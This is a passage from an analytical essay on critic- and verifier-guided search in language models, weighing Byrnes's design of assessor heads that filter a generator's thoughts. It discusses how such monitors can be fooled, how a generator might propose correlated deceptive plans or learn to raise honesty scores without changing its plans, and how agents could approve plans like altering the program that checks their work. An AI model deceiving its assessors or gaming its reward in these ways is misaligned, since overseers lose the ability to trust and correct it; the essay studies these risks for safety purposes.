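Their remedy resembles the monitor that Byrnes hoped could detect when an AI's thoughts were too unfamiliar for its assessors. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Large prediction errors indicate an unusual answer, so they subtracted a penalty for these errors from the answer's score. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the grade-school problems and 11.0% on the harder ones. For those, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer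 did better, at 22.1%, so including the reward model's scores lowered accuracy.

The penalty is useful evidence for Byrnes's idea, but it can also apply to a thought that is unusual because it is good. This could be a serious problem for an AI that is supposed to invent things.

An assessor can also do damage by rejecting good thoughts. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared guided searches with models that tried each problem several times. A problem counted as solved if any final answer was correct. The guided searches did better with one final answer but worse with 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures they analyzed, a critic had discarded partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer. This measure favors many varied attempts, so the disadvantage might be smaller for a system that has to settle on one answer,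 but an assessor that rejects a line of thought early still can't take into account how it would have turned out.

These problems remain even if the system compares only a few thoughts at a time, because a long task involves many choices. A system that considers eight possibilities for each of 100 thoughts considers 800 in total. If one in a thousand would fool the assessor, there is about a 55% chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰) that at least one of the 800 would.

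### What the generator brings with it

A language model already has habits from text and from any reinforcement learning before developers add assessors to it, whereas the thought generator in Byrnes's model can't pursue anything by itself. The essay describes the agency of models that have been through RLHF as "smeared" through their weights. It says its design probably can't do much with such models directly, so the design would start from a pretrained model. But a pretrained model can imitate scheming people as well as good ones, so the assessors would still have to tell them apart.

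How well they could do this depends on whether bad thoughts arise independently. Suppose 10% of the generator's thoughts are deceptive and it proposes four at a time. If the four are independent, all of them will be deceptive only 0.01% of the time (0.1⁴), so a good honesty head could almost always select one that isn't. But all four come from the same network reading the same context. If something in that context makes the network deceptive, it may propose four versions of one deceptive plan, and even the best of them would be deceptive.

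Training the generator to score high on the honesty head would carry much the same risk as penalizing a model's written reasoning, because the generator might learn to raise its score without changing its plans. Without such training, the assessors would filter the generator's thoughts without teaching it to produce better ones.

The experiments with evaluators provide little evidence about this. Liu and colleagues warn that their search could lead a model to write harmful text that it wouldn't have written otherwise, especially if somebody tampered with the critic. Bhandari and colleagues found that their agents tested their programs more and repeated failed commands less, but these better working habits would also help an agent with bad aims. A more direct test would be to add honesty and harm heads to a model that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, then check whether it still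 deceived people in situations the heads weren't trained on.

An evaluator can also make a model worse at something the evaluator doesn't measure, as human ratings of Liu and colleagues' system show. Raters preferred the search's text for its positive tone, 49% to 27%, but more often found the policy's own text on topic, 44% to 37%. The critic predicted positive sentiment, and using it to guide the search may have made the text less relevant.

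### The return of foresight

Several of Byrnes's warnings depend on a system evaluating its plans, which a language model would do if it had a critic that chose among its thoughts. The system could then approve a plan it had never tried, such as changing the program that checks its work.

How much foresight the model gains depends on what the evaluators predict. An evaluator that judges only whether the current sentence is honest adds very little, while one that predicts whether a task will eventually succeed adds a lot. Developers might prefer the first kind for safety, but the second may perform better. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same search reached 45.7% with their critic and 40.2% with a reward model that judged whether each step was correct. The two had different training data, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests why developers could be tempted to add foresight.

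Bhandari and colleagues prove that a guided agent earns at least as much reward on average as an unguided one if, in the situations the guided agent reaches, the selected actions have at least as high a value as the generator's usual choices. The result holds for any reward within fixed limits, including one with a loophole. A selector that gets better at predicting reward can therefore lead the agent to the loophole more reliably.

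These experiments measured foresight about correct answers, positive text and completed tasks, but not whether a critic makes a model more likely to plan to control its reward or pursue goals beyond its current task. An honesty or harm head might reject such plans, but it would have to detect them the first time they came up, when they might resemble nothing in its training. Because the heads in this design don't learn in use, the system could approve the same harmful plan repeatedly until somebody noticed and retrained the heads.
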